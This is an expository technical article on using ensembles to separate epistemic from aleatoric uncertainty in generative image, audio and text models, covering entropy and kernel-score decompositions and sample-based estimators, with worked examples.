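# Using ensembles to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty in generative models of images, audio and text

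## Two kinds of uncertainty and what an ensemble adds

A generative model is a machine-learning system that produces new images, sounds or text resembling its training data. Given the same input twice, it will usually produce two different outputs, and this can happen for two reasons. The first is aleatoric uncertainty (from *alea*, Latin for a die): many outputs may be right for that input, so even a model with nothing left to learn should produce varied outputs. The second is epistemic uncertainty: the model may not have learned which outputs are right, so its outputs vary among the possibilities. More data or a better model could reduce this second kind.

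Comparing several models trained for the same task could separate the two kinds of uncertainty. Roughly, differences between the models count as epistemic uncertainty, and the spread of each model's own outputs counts as aleatoric. The approach was developed in classification, where a model chooses from a short list of labels, and it must be adapted for models that generate images or text.

### Why one model is not enough

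*Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of asking a language model to name an animal that lives in the desert. The model may answer "camel", "fennec fox" and "scorpion" on three tries, and all three are right. If the same model is asked three times for the birthplace of an obscure botanist who never appeared in its training data, it may name three different towns, at most one of them right. Language models seldom decline such questions, and *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (2024) notes that they tend to invent a coherent but false answer when asked about a person who may not exist.

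The usual scores cannot distinguish these prompts. If N answers are equally valid, a model that has learned this perfectly gives each one a probability of 1/N. The standard uncertainty score for an answer is minus the logarithm of its probability, so each answer scores log N, as Goloburda and colleagues point out. With sixteen desert animals, that is 4 bits. A model that can only narrow the botanist's birthplace to sixteen equally likely towns also gives each a probability of 1/16, and therefore the same score of 4 bits.

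No score computed only from one model's output distribution can show how large the model's epistemic error is, as *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) proves. Suppose the model assigns a probability distribution p to K possible answers. If the true distribution is also p, the model has no epistemic error. But the truth might instead be a single answer, the one to which p gives the least probability. That probability is at most 1/K, so the model's error is at least log K, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how poorly one distribution approximates another). Any score computed from p is the same in both cases, so it can't distinguish them.

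The experiments agree with the proof. Tomov and colleagues tested six versions of open language models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. They measured how often the entropy of a model's answers, a measure of their variety, correctly showed which of two questions had the higher epistemic error. It did so for 73 to 91 per cent of pairs when questions had one right answer, but for only 52 to 59 per cent on a set of questions with several valid answers, where chance is 50. They estimated the true distribution of answers from how often each fact appears in Wikipedia, which is a rough method, but the drop is large.

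Goloburda and colleagues controlled for subject matter by writing 539 questions in matched versions, one with a single answer and one with several. The three models they tested did no worse on the many-answer versions (70.5 to 76.6 per cent correct, against 64.7 to 69.0), but the uncertainty scores tracked answer quality less well on those versions. Combining scores does not seem to solve the problem, since in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) a separate classifier for ambiguous questions still added information about which answers would be wrong.

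The difference matters because a system should respond differently to each kind of uncertainty. *From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman et al., 2026) contrasts "Who won the championship in 2024?", where a system should ask which championship the user means, with a clear question about a niche fact, where it should hedge or look the answer up. For the desert animal, none of these steps is needed because any of the sampled answers will do.

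### The coin

A coin separates the two kinds of uncertainty cleanly. Code heads as 1 and tails as 0, write p for the true probability of heads, and let somebody estimate p by p̂, the share of heads in n past tosses. Gruber (2025), in *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores*, uses the average squared error of p̂ as a forecast of the next toss Y, which splits into three parts:

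E[(p̂ − Y)²] = (E[p̂] − p)² + Var(p̂) + p(1 − p)

The first term is the bias, the gap between the average estimate and the truth. It is zero here because the share of heads equals p on average. Var(p̂), the variance of the estimate, is p(1 − p)/n, because a single toss has variance p(1 − p) and averaging n independent tosses divides that by n. It approaches zero as n grows. The last term, p(1 − p), is the noise in the next toss, which more data cannot reduce.

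For a fair coin, p = 0.5 and the noise is 0.25. After 10 tosses, the variance of the estimated probability is 0.025, a typical error of about 16 percentage points. After 1,000 tosses it is 0.00025, or about 1.6 percentage points. The total error has fallen from 0.275 to 0.25025, nearly all of it noise. Someone who has never seen the coin and someone who has tossed it a thousand times may well both offer even odds on the next toss. The statistician Ronald Fisher, whom Gruber quotes, called not knowing the chances and knowing them to be equal "two quite different states of knowledge".

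Two features of the coin example also apply to neural networks. First, p is unknown, so the noise term must use the estimate p̂ instead. If a fair coin lands heads seven times in ten tosses, the estimated noise is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, while the true value is 0.25. Likewise, a network gives only an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty, which includes the model's errors. Second, the variance describes how much p̂ would change across many repetitions of the whole set of ten tosses. A coin has a simple formula for this variance but a large neural network does not, so the practical way to see the spread is to produce several estimates.

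Aleatoric uncertainty is irreducible only for a given set of inputs. *JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that predicts from price and floor area whether a house will sell within a month. Among many houses with the same price and floor area, some sell in that time and others don't, and more records of the same kind will not change that. Adding the location to the inputs removes much of this noise. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) goes further and calls the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty a modelling convention rather than a property of the data.

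### Ensembles and the entropy rule

An ensemble is a set of models trained for the same task, and each model in it is a member. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) gives the recipe most people still follow. It is to train several networks, five by default, each on the entire training set and differing only in their random starting weights and the order of the data, and then average their predicted probabilities with equal weight. Such a set is a seed ensemble, because only the random seed changes between members, and the average is the pooled distribution. Ten years later, Gillis and Trappenberg still treat deep ensembles as the gold standard for uncertainty estimates, but also as one of the options that need the most computation.

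The pooled distribution alone doesn't distinguish epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. Heiss and colleagues compare a panel of doctors who are all too unsure to make a diagnosis with a panel whose doctors are each sure of their diagnoses but contradict one another. The two panels look the same when their opinions are averaged.

Entropy, the usual measure of how spread out a distribution is, recovers the difference. For a distribution that gives outcome i the probability pᵢ, it is H(p) = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, and an even choice between two outcomes has an entropy of 1 bit. Write p₁ to p_M for the distributions of the M members and p̄ for their average. Then

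H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ H(p_m) + I

The entropy of the pooled distribution equals the average entropy of the members plus a remainder I, which is never negative. This remainder is the mutual information between the outcome and the choice of member, which is how much one would learn from the outcome about which member produced it. If all members predict the same distribution, one learns nothing and I is zero. The table shows this calculation for two models and a yes-or-no question.

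| Probability of "yes" in each model | Pooled entropy | Average member entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| 90% and 10% | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| 100% and 0% | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |

*Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2017) treats the average member entropy as aleatoric uncertainty and the mutual information as epistemic. It uses a probability distribution over network weights instead of a handful of separately trained networks, but the algebra is the same. The paper also gives a version with variances, in which the total variance equals the variance of the members' average predictions plus the average of the members' variances. For the two undecided models this is 0.25 = 0 + 0.25, and for the two opposed models it is 0.25 = 0.25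 + 0.

They tried the entropy version on a curve with noise that changes along its length, using 750 points concentrated in three places and sparse in between. The mutual information was high where points were scarce, which is where new data would help. The total entropy was not specifically high there. When they used each quantity to choose which points to collect next, the mutual information gave clearly better predictions in two of three problems and about the same in the third. These are toy problems with one or two dimensions, chosen so that the right answer is visible.

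For language models, an ensemble most clearly helps detect errors that a model repeats. If a model gives the same wrong answer on every try, its samples don't vary and so don't reveal the error. *Uncovering Confident Failures* therefore adds a term for disagreement within a small ensemble of language models of similar size. The term is the gap between how similar answers are across models and how similar they are within one model. In *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), disagreement between models was significantly higher for wrong answers than for right ones, even among the 5 per cent of cases with the lowest single-model uncertainty score. The advantage shrank as that score rose.

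It is debatable whether disagreement between models should always be called epistemic uncertainty. Tomov and colleagues observe that if two models are certain of opposite answers, and both answers are equally valid, the models' pooled distribution is exactly right.

### How generative models produce their outputs

A diffusion model, the type used in many image generators, starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps until a picture is left. Starting from different noise produces a different picture.

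Flow models use a learned transformation to turn a noise sample into an output. In flow matching, a common recent form, the network learns a velocity for every point along the way, and a solver follows these velocities from the noise to the output. *Flow Matching with Uncertainty Quantification and Guidance* (2026) stresses that this path is deterministic, so all the variety comes from the starting noise. Training fits only the average velocity at each point. As *Posterior Flow Matching* (2026) explains, this average gives a direction but does not show how widely the possible endpoints are spread out.

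An autoregressive language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the program draws one and adds it to the text, which becomes the input for the next step. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of the chosen tokens, so an answer made of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has probability 0.36.

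Language models compute probabilities as they generate text, although a commercial service may return only the text. Diffusion and flow-matching models ordinarily return only a sample. One can compute the probability density of a flow-matching model's output, but this takes considerable extra computation. Older flow models, built from invertible layers, provide the density directly.

### Why the rule does not carry over

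The entropy formula sums over all possible outcomes. For a classifier with ten labels, the sum has ten terms. Even a small greyscale image, with 28 by 28 pixels and 256 shades, has about 10^1888 possible values, and an answer of twenty tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10^94. No computer can enumerate either. With a language model, one can at least estimate the entropy by sampling answers and averaging their negative log probabilities.

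When a model returns only samples, its entropy has to be estimated from them, and counting how often each output occurs gives meaningless results. Suppose we draw ten images from each of two identical image models. All twenty will differ in some pixel, so counting gives each model an entropy of log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, and the pool an entropy of log₂ 20, or 4.32 bits. The mutual information is the difference, 1 bit, which is the same as for two classifiers that put all their probability on opposite answers, although the image models are identical. More refined estimators use the distances between neighbouring samples. Depeweg and colleagues used one of these and warned that estimating entropy in high dimensions is hard.

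The image example also shows that outputs can agree without being identical. A portrait shifted by one pixel is still the same portrait, and "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" are the same answer to a question about France's capital. For short factual answers, Tomov and colleagues take the common approach of grouping sampled answers by meaning and treating each group as a class, which turns the problem back into classification. Photographs of a street or recordings of a sentence do not fall into such groups.

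One can avoid entropy by comparing a single summary of each model's output. *Native Extrapolation Awareness in Flow-Based Conditional Generation* (2026) describes three flow-matching models that differ only in their random starting weights. For a given input, the method takes each model's average output and measures how far these averages lie from their common mean. The distance is small for familiar kinds of input and grows for inputs outside the valid range. However, this measure misses differences between distributions that have the same average. If one model always produces a mid-grey square while another produces black squares half the time and white squares the other half, the measured disagreement is zero. Detecting that difference requires comparing whole distributions from samples alone, using a kernel, which is a function that gives a graded score of how similar two outputs are.

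## Splitting a generative model's error into noise, bias and variance

Comparing outputs in pairs distinguishes the model that draws only grey squares from the one that draws black and white squares equally often. Two pictures from the grey model always match, while two from the other match only half the time. Gruber and Buettner (2024), in *A Bias-Variance-Covariance Decomposition of Kernel Scores for Generative Models*, built a measure of error from such comparisons. They proved that this error splits into noise, bias and variance, as the error of the coin forecast does. The variance is the part that an ensemble can estimate.

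### Distributions as points

Write k(x, y) for the similarity score that a kernel gives to two outputs, x and y. The identity kernel returns 1 if the outputs are identical and 0 otherwise. The radial basis function (RBF) kernel gives graded scores:

k(x, y) = exp(−g‖x − y‖²)

Here ‖x − y‖ is the ordinary distance between two lists of numbers, such as the pixel values of two images. For text, the numbers usually come from an embedding, a vector that a pretrained network assigns to each output so that outputs with similar meanings have nearby vectors. The constant g sets how fast similarity falls with distance. A small g makes the kernel wide, so even distant outputs count as similar.

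A similarity score k is a kernel if it is symmetric and, for any outputs x₁ to xₙ and any weights a₁ to aₙ, the sum of aᵢaⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all pairs is never negative. Each output x then has a vector φ(x), possibly with infinitely many components, such that k(x, y) is the inner product of φ(x) and φ(y), meaning the sum of the products of their matching components. With the identity kernel and three possible outputs, the vectors are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1).

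The average of φ(x) over everything a model might output is a single point, the mean embedding of the model's distribution. For the identity kernel, this point is the list of probabilities. For the RBF kernel on single numbers, it is an infinite list of weighted averages of 1, x, x², x³ and so on, so it reflects the whole shape of the distribution. A kernel is characteristic if two different distributions never share a mean embedding. Gruber gives the RBF kernel as an example. A polynomial kernel, by contrast, captures only averages of powers up to a fixed degree. *Signature-Kernel Based Evaluation Metrics for Robust Probabilistic and Tail-Event Forecasting* (2026) points out that a characteristic kernel compares more than the means of two samples.

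Nobody needs to compute these infinite lists. The inner product of two mean embeddings equals the average similarity between an output X from distribution P and an independent output Y from distribution Q:

⟨P, Q⟩ = E[k(X, Y)]

Samples are enough to estimate that average. Write ‖P‖² for ⟨P, P⟩, the average similarity of two independent draws from P. Two definitions follow:

- The kernel entropy of P is −‖P‖², minus the average similarity of two draws. More varied outputs give a higher value.
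- The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between P and Q is the distance between their mean embeddings. Its square is ‖P‖² + ‖Q‖² − 2⟨P, Q⟩, the average similarity within each distribution minus twice the average similarity between them.

As a worked example, let black squares have brightness 0, grey 0.5 and white 1, and use the RBF kernel with g = 1. Black and white then have a similarity of exp(−1) = 0.368, and grey has a similarity of exp(−0.25) = 0.779 to either. Two draws from the grey model are always identical, so its kernel entropy is −1. Two draws from the black-and-white model match half the time, so its kernel entropy is −(1 + 0.368)/2 = −0.684. The squared MMD between the models is 1 + 0.684 − 2 × 0.779 = 0.126. It would be zero if the kernel captured only mean brightness, which is 0.5 for both models.

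### Scoring a distribution against one outcome

The MMD compares two distributions, but a dataset often has only one true outcome per input, such as one reference answer to a question. The kernel score needs only one outcome y:

S(P, y) = ‖P‖² − 2E[k(X, y)]

where X is a draw from the model's distribution P. Lower is better. The expression E[k(X, y)] rewards outputs that resemble what actually happened, and ‖P‖² penalises a model for repeating itself.

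Without the penalty, a model that produces a picture that never occurs could score better than the correct model. Suppose the true outcome is a black or white square with equal probability. A grey square has an average similarity of 0.779 to the outcome, while the outputs of the correct black-and-white model average 0.684. With the penalty, the grey model scores 1 − 2 × 0.779 = −0.558 and the correct model scores 0.684 − 2 × 0.684 = −0.684, which is better. The difference of 0.126 is the squared MMD between the two models.

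A loss with this property is a proper score, meaning that no prediction does better than the true distribution on average over outcomes. The score is strictly proper if every other prediction does worse. *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores* (2022) lists several familiar forecasting losses as kernel scores, including the Brier score and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), a common loss for forecasts of a single number. Jung (2026), in *Nonparametric Distribution Regression Re-calibration*, obtains the CRPS by setting k(x, y) = −½|x − y|, which meets a slightly weaker condition than the one above. The entropy for this score is half the average distance between two draws.

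The Brier score comes from the identity kernel. If P gives answer i the probability pᵢ, two draws match with probability Σpᵢ², and a draw matches the true answer y with probability p_y. The kernel score is therefore Σpᵢ² − 2p_y. Adding 1 gives

Σ (pᵢ − 1[i = y])²

where 1[i = y] is 1 for the true answer and 0 for the others. This is the Brier score, the squared error of the predicted probabilities summed over all answers. The added 1 is the same for every prediction, so it doesn't affect which one is best.

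### The theorem and its derivation

Training is partly random. With other training data or other starting weights, the same procedure would have produced another model, and so another output distribution P̂ for the same input. Imagine repeating the training endlessly, and let E[P̂] be the equal mixture of all the resulting distributions. Let Q be the true distribution of outcomes Y for this input. Gruber and Buettner's theorem is

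E[S(P̂, Y)] = −‖Q‖² + ‖E[P̂] − Q‖² + E‖P̂ − E[P̂]‖²

The left-hand side is the expected kernel score of a newly trained model. On the right are three terms:

- **Noise**, −‖Q‖², is the kernel entropy of the true distribution. It remains even if the model is perfect.
- **Bias**, ‖E[P̂] − Q‖², is the squared distance from the average prediction to the truth.
- **Variance**, E‖P̂ − E[P̂]‖², is the average squared distance of a single model from the average prediction. Gruber and Buettner call it the distributional variance.

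The proof needs only the expansion of a square, once each distribution is a point. Start with one trained model P̂ and average its score over the outcomes. The average of k(X, Y) is ⟨P̂, Q⟩, so the expected score is ‖P̂‖² − 2⟨P̂, Q⟩. Adding and subtracting ‖Q‖² completes the square:

‖P̂‖² − 2⟨P̂, Q⟩ = ‖P̂ − Q‖² − ‖Q‖²

So the expected score of any one model is its squared MMD from the truth, plus the noise. Next, average over training runs. Call the average prediction C, and go from P̂ to Q by way of C:

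P̂ − Q = (P̂ − C) + (C − Q)

The squared length of the left-hand side is ‖P̂ − C‖² + ‖C − Q‖² plus twice the inner product of P̂ − C and C − Q. C − Q is the same for every run, and P̂ − C averages to zero because C is the mean of P̂ over runs. The inner product therefore averages to zero, which leaves the variance and the bias. This result requires the new outcome to be independent of the training run and all the averages to be finite. It holds for any model architecture and any shape of the model's distribution that meet these conditions.

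For a coin, the identity kernel gives twice the formula from the previous section, because the Brier score adds the error for heads to the error for tails. After ten tosses of a fair coin, the expected Brier score is 0.55, of which 0.5 is noise and 0.05 is variance.

The squares show how different failures contribute to different error terms. In each row of the table below, the truth is black or white with equal probability.

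| What training produces | Noise | Bias | Variance | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every model draws black and white equally often | −0.684 | 0 | 0 | −0.684 |
| Every model draws only grey | −0.684 | 0.126 | 0 | −0.558 |
| Half the models draw only black, the other half only white | −0.684 | 0 | 0.316 | −0.368 |

In the last row, each model misses half of the possible outcomes, but their mixture is correct, so all of the excess error is variance. Pooling these models would remove that error, but pooling would not reduce the error of models that all draw grey.

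How much pooling helps depends on how independent the models are, and the theorem has a second part that covers this. If n models with equal variance are pooled, the bias stays the same and the variance becomes

(1/n) × variance of one model + ((n − 1)/n) × covariance between two models

The covariance is the average inner product of two models' deviations from C. It is zero for independent training runs, so pooling ten such models cuts the variance to a tenth. Gruber and Buettner also considered snapshots of one image generator after successive passes through its training data, which are far less independent. They estimated a variance of 0.0052 and a covariance of 0.0049. By the formula, pooling ten snapshots lowers the variance only to about 0.0049, whereas pooling ten independent models would lower it to 0.0005.

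### The same split for an ensemble

The theorem averages over all possible training runs, but a user has only a few models. A related identity holds exactly for any M members P₁ to P_M with pooled distribution P̄:

−‖P̄‖² = (1/M) Σ (−‖P_m‖²) + (1/M) Σ ‖P_m − P̄‖²

In words, the kernel entropy of the pooled distribution equals the average kernel entropy of the members plus the average squared distance of the members from the pool. These last two quantities are the entropy term and the variance term. To derive the identity, expand each squared distance:

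‖P_m − P̄‖² = ‖P_m‖² − 2⟨P_m, P̄⟩ + ‖P̄‖²

The average of ⟨P_m, P̄⟩ over the members is ‖P̄‖², because P̄ is the average of the P_m. The average squared distance is therefore the average of ‖P_m‖² minus ‖P̄‖², and rearranging gives the identity.

It has the same form as the entropy rule for classifiers, with kernel entropy in place of Shannon entropy and the variance term in place of mutual information. With the identity kernel, the three pairs of models from the previous section's table give these values:

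| Probability of "yes" in each model | Pooled kernel entropy | Entropy term | Variance term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 90% and 10% | −0.5 | −0.82 | 0.32 |
| 100% and 0% | −0.5 | −1 | 0.5 |

The kernel entropies in this table are negative, and adding 1 to any of them gives the probability that two draws differ. For the undecided pair, two draws differ half the time, whether they come from the same model or from the pool. For the opposed pair, two draws from the same model never differ, but two draws from the pool differ half the time, so all of that variation comes from the choice of model.

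Every quantity in the identity is an average similarity, so, unlike Shannon entropy, it can be estimated from samples alone. The identity also works for identical image models, where counting matching outputs fails because no two pictures match in every pixel. A picture from one such model is on average as similar to a picture from the other as to a second picture from the same model, so the variance term is zero. For any two-member ensemble, the variance term is a quarter of the squared MMD between the members.

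A small ensemble understates how much training runs vary, because its members lie closer to their own average than to the average of all possible runs. With M independent members, the variance term averages (M − 1)/M of the full variance, which is half for two members. The usual sample variance estimator corrects for this by dividing by M − 1 instead of M.

### What takes the place of the unknown terms

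As with the coin, the true noise is unknown, so users substitute the kernel entropy of the models. They leave out the bias because finding it would require true outcomes for that input. The entropy term then serves as an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty and the variance term as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. Gruber proposes this substitution but cautions that it is unclear whether the approximation is appropriate for complex predictions.

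The entropy and variance terms can be badly misleading because neither reflects bias. If every model draws only grey, the entropy term is −1 and the variance term is 0, the same as for a set of models that are certain and right. Yet the grey models have an excess error of 0.126, all of it bias.

Even without bias, the entropy term is lower than the noise by exactly the variance. Applied to all possible training runs, the identity gives the average kernel entropy of a model as the kernel entropy of E[P̂] minus the variance. If there is no bias, E[P̂] is the true distribution, so its kernel entropy is the noise. For models that draw only black or only white, the entropy term is −1 and the noise is −0.684, and the difference of 0.316 is the variance. The estimate of aleatoric uncertainty is thus least reliable where the models disagree most, at least when they have no bias. Under the same condition,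 the pooled kernel entropy equals the noise, not the total error.

With one true outcome per input, the average kernel score over many inputs estimates the sum of noise, bias and variance. Subtracting the variance leaves the sum of noise and bias. Separating those two requires knowing ‖Q‖², the similarity between two independent true outcomes for the same input. A dataset with one answer per question lacks this information, but an artificial data source can supply it by producing many outcomes for each input.

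### How the kernel's width changes the split

The theorem holds for every kernel, but the choice of kernel affects the sizes of its terms and can change how inputs rank by them. The RBF kernel shows this at its two extremes. The argument below is derived from the formula, not from experiments.

Take a very wide kernel first. When g is small, exp(−g‖x − y‖²) is close to 1 − g‖x − y‖². The average squared distance between two independent draws from a distribution is twice its variance, summed over all the numbers that make up an output. Hence the kernel entropy is about −1 + 2g × variance. Put this into the identity, cancel the −1 on both sides and divide by 2g:

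variance of the pool = average variance of the members + variance of the members' mean outputs

This is the law of total variance, the variance version of Depeweg and colleagues' entropy rule. Gillis and Trappenberg present it as the split for regression, which means predicting numbers. The kernel's variance term is now 2g times the variance of the members' mean outputs. With a very wide kernel, the comparison therefore depends on little more than averages, and the grey model is again almost indistinguishable from the black-and-white one.

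With a very narrow kernel, g is large and any two different outputs have a similarity near zero. Images and recordings almost never repeat exactly, so their average similarities are also near zero. The entropy and variance terms then approach zero for every input and no longer distinguish one input from another. Short text answers do repeat, and for them a very narrow kernel becomes the identity kernel, which still gives useful values.

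The next table gives exact values for two pairs of models that each output a single number drawn from a normal distribution. In the first pair, the means are −1 and 1 and both standard deviations are 1. In the second, both means are 0 and the standard deviations are 0.5 and 2.

| g | Different means: entropy term | Different means: variance term | Different spreads: entropy term | Different spreads: variance term |
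|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | −0.998 | 0.0020 | −0.996 | 0.00001 |
| 0.1 | −0.845 | 0.105 | −0.787 | 0.026 |
| 1 | −0.447 | 0.123 | −0.475 | 0.075 |
| 10,000 | −0.005 | 0.0016 | −0.006 | 0.0014 |

With the widest kernel, the variance term is about 200 times larger for the pair with different means. At g = 1 it is less than twice as large, so the kernel is sensitive to both kinds of disagreement. With the narrowest kernel, both terms are very small, and a few samples from each model would rarely include two outputs close enough to give a kernel value noticeably above zero.

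The choice of g matters more in high dimensions. If an image had 784 independent pixel values, each with a variance of 1, two draws would have an average similarity of (1 + 4g)^(−392). That is about 10^(−274) for g = 1 but 0.14 for g = 1/784. A value of g that works for single numbers can therefore make the similarity between images almost zero, so it makes sense to divide g by the number of pixels, as Gruber and Buettner did.

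In *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression*, Bülte, Sale and colleagues (2026) studied the choice of kernel more generally. They proved that certain properties of a kernel correspond to how the resulting uncertainty measures behave, such as how sensitive they are to extreme values. In their experiments, different kernels led to different trade-offs, and none suited every task.

### Other scores and Bregman information

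Kernel scores are one family of proper scores, and Gruber and Buettner had already proved a more general theorem in *Uncertainty Estimates of Predictions via a General Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2022). For any strictly proper score, the expected error is again noise plus bias plus a variance. The noise is the entropy that belongs to the score, meaning the expected score of a perfect prediction. The variance takes the form of a Bregman information, which for a random quantity X and a convex (upward-curving) function f is

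E[f(X)] − f(E[X])

Because f curves upwards, its average over several points is never lower than its value at their average, and the gap grows as the points spread out. With f(x) = x², the gap is the ordinary variance. If X is a mean embedding and f(X) is its squared length, the gap is the variance term.

The average in the general theorem need not be an average of probabilities. For the log score (minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true outcome), it is an average of log probabilities. For the earlier pair of models that give "yes" 90 and 10 per cent, the average log probability of each answer is the logarithm of √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3. The values for the two answers sum to 0.6, so the Bregman information is −log₂ 0.6, or 0.74 bits, while the mutual information is only 0.53 bits. For two certain and opposed models, the mutual information is 1 bit, but the Bregman information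 is infinite. Mutual information, the usual measure of disagreement between classifiers, is therefore not the variance in the error decomposition under the log score.

For kernel scores, the gap between pooled and average entropy equals the variance in the theorem, because the average of the members' mean embeddings is the mean embedding of the pooled distribution. One can sample from that pool by picking a member at random and taking one of its outputs. Gruber shows that the kernel theorem is a special case of the general formula, but the kernel theorem also holds for kernel scores that are not strictly proper and includes the covariance formula for models that are not independent.

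Other researchers start from the entropy gap. For any proper score, the entropy of a mixture is at least the average entropy of its parts, and Jung uses the difference as a generalised mutual information. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) divides the expected loss into an irreducible part and an excess due to the learner's imperfect knowledge. In a follow-up, *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (2025), Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier define epistemic uncertainty as the expected fall in loss from learning which model is correct. This gives mutual information for the log score and an expected squared difference for the Brier score. The definition also applies to the zero-one loss, which only counts wrong guesses. An ensemble of two models that give "yes" probabilities of 90 and 60 per cent then has no epistemic uncertainty, because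 "yes" is the best guess under either model.

*Uncertainty Quantification for Regression Using Proper Scoring Rules* (Fishkov, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2025) extends this approach to regression. The excess loss compares a prediction with the true distribution, which is unknown and must be replaced by an estimate from the ensemble. The paper lists three ways to choose this estimate and three ways to choose the prediction, giving nine versions of the epistemic term. With squared error, comparing each member with the average of all members gives the variance of their means, while comparing every member with every other gives exactly twice that. Published epistemic values are therefore hard to compare unless the reader knows which version each one uses.

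Fishkov and colleagues also found that epistemic measures can depend on how much noise the models predict. They took a set of normal distributions with means between −1 and 1 and variances between 1 and 2, then raised every variance by 1 without changing the means. The epistemic measures based on squared error stayed the same, while those based on the other scores, including the CRPS, fell or, in a few versions, stayed the same. The RBF kernel behaves similarly. For two models with means of −1 and 1 and g = 1, raising both standard deviations from 1 to 2 reduces the variance term from 0.123 to 0.025, since wider distributions overlap more. A low variance term may therefore mean that the models agree, or only that each predicts a wide range of outcomes.

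Mathematics alone does not determine which score to use. Hofman and colleagues compared several scores on three tasks for classifiers. When a model can decline to answer uncertain inputs, the score should ideally match the loss used to judge its answers. Mutual information worked best for detecting inputs unlike the training data. For choosing which examples to label next, the epistemic measure from the zero-one loss consistently outperformed the rest.

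## Estimating disagreement from generated samples

Gruber and Buettner estimate the variance term by comparing how similar outputs from the same model are with how similar outputs from different models are. The method needs only generated outputs, so it also works for a commercial model whose probabilities users can't access.

### The procedure

Sampling has two stages. Choose n models trained for the same task, then draw m outputs from each of them for the same input, with m at least 2. The calculation takes three steps:

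1. For each model, average the kernel over all pairs of its outputs, leaving out each output paired with itself. The mean over the n models is the within-model similarity, W.
2. For each pair of models, average the kernel over the m² pairs made of one output from each. The mean over all pairs of models is the between-model similarity, B.
3. Subtract. The estimated variance is W − B, and the estimated entropy term is −W.

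With X_ij for output j of model i, the two averages are

W = 1/(nm(m − 1)) × Σ k(X_ij, X_it), summed over all models i and all outputs j ≠ t

B = 1/(n(n − 1)m²) × Σ k(X_ij, X_st), summed over all models i ≠ s and all outputs j and t

In a simple example, model 1 generates A, A, B and model 2 generates B, B, A. We compare outputs using the identity kernel, which returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

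| Pairs | Number of pairs | Matches | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within model 1 | 3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Within model 2 | 3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Between the models | 9 | 4 | 4/9 |

So W is 1/3, B is 4/9 and the estimated variance is −1/9.

The estimator is unbiased. Two different outputs of one model have an expected similarity of E‖P̂‖². Outputs of two independently trained models are independent draws from the mixture of all possible models, so their expected similarity is ‖E[P̂]‖². The first quantity minus the second is the variance in the kernel-score theorem. This argument requires independent draws, so each output needs its own random noise. The section on images covers methods that deliberately share noise between models, and estimators built from pairwise distances.

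### Negative estimates

A variance cannot be negative, yet the example gave −1/9. Suppose that both models in fact produce A and B equally often. Their true disagreement is zero, and an estimator that is sometimes too high must sometimes be too low to be right on average. Listing every possible set of three outputs from each model gives the following results:

| Estimate | Probability | Example |
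|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | AAA and BBB |
| 1/3 | 19% | AAA and ABB |
| 0 | 22% | AAA and AAB |
| −1/9 | 28% | AAB and ABB |
| −2/9 | 28% | AAB and AAB |

The average is exactly zero, although more than half of the estimates are negative. The lowest value occurs when both models give the same mixed sample. In that case, 5 of 9 pairs match between the models, because each output is also paired with its own counterpart. Only 1 of 3 pairs matches within a model, since an output cannot be paired with itself.

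A negative estimate for one input usually means that any disagreement is too small to show above the sampling noise. Replacing negative estimates with zero would raise the average estimate in this example from 0 to 0.09, so an average over a test set should include the negative values unchanged.

Some scores can also be negative because they assess one model at a time. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* subtracts a language model's similarity to other models from its within-model similarity. Suppose the scored model answers A 60 per cent of the time and B 40 per cent, and the only other model always answers A. The within-model similarity is 0.52 and the between-model similarity is 0.6, so the score is −0.08 even with unlimited samples. The other model's score is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, and the average of the two scores is 0.16, which equals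 W − B. The one-sided score is low for a model whose answers vary more than those of its peers, even when the models disagree.

### How sampling noise leaks into disagreement

Keeping the self-pairs prevents a negative estimate. In the example, models 1 and 2 then each have nine ordered pairs, five of which match. The within-model similarity rises to 5/9, and the estimate becomes 5/9 − 4/9 = +1/9. *Measure Transport with Kernel Stein Discrepancy* (2020) describes the same trade-off for a related kernel measure, where the estimate is unbiased without the self-pairs and non-negative with them.

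The bias has a simple formula for any kernel that gives an output a similarity of 1 to itself, as the identity and RBF kernels do. Of a model's m² ordered pairs, m are self-pairs. The other m(m − 1) have an expected similarity of ‖P‖². The expected average over all of them is

(1/m) × 1 + ((m − 1)/m) × ‖P‖² = ‖P‖² + (1 − ‖P‖²)/m

The extra part, (1 − ‖P‖²)/m, is variation among samples from the same model that the calculation counts as disagreement between models. It raises the estimated variance and lowers the estimated entropy term by the same amount.

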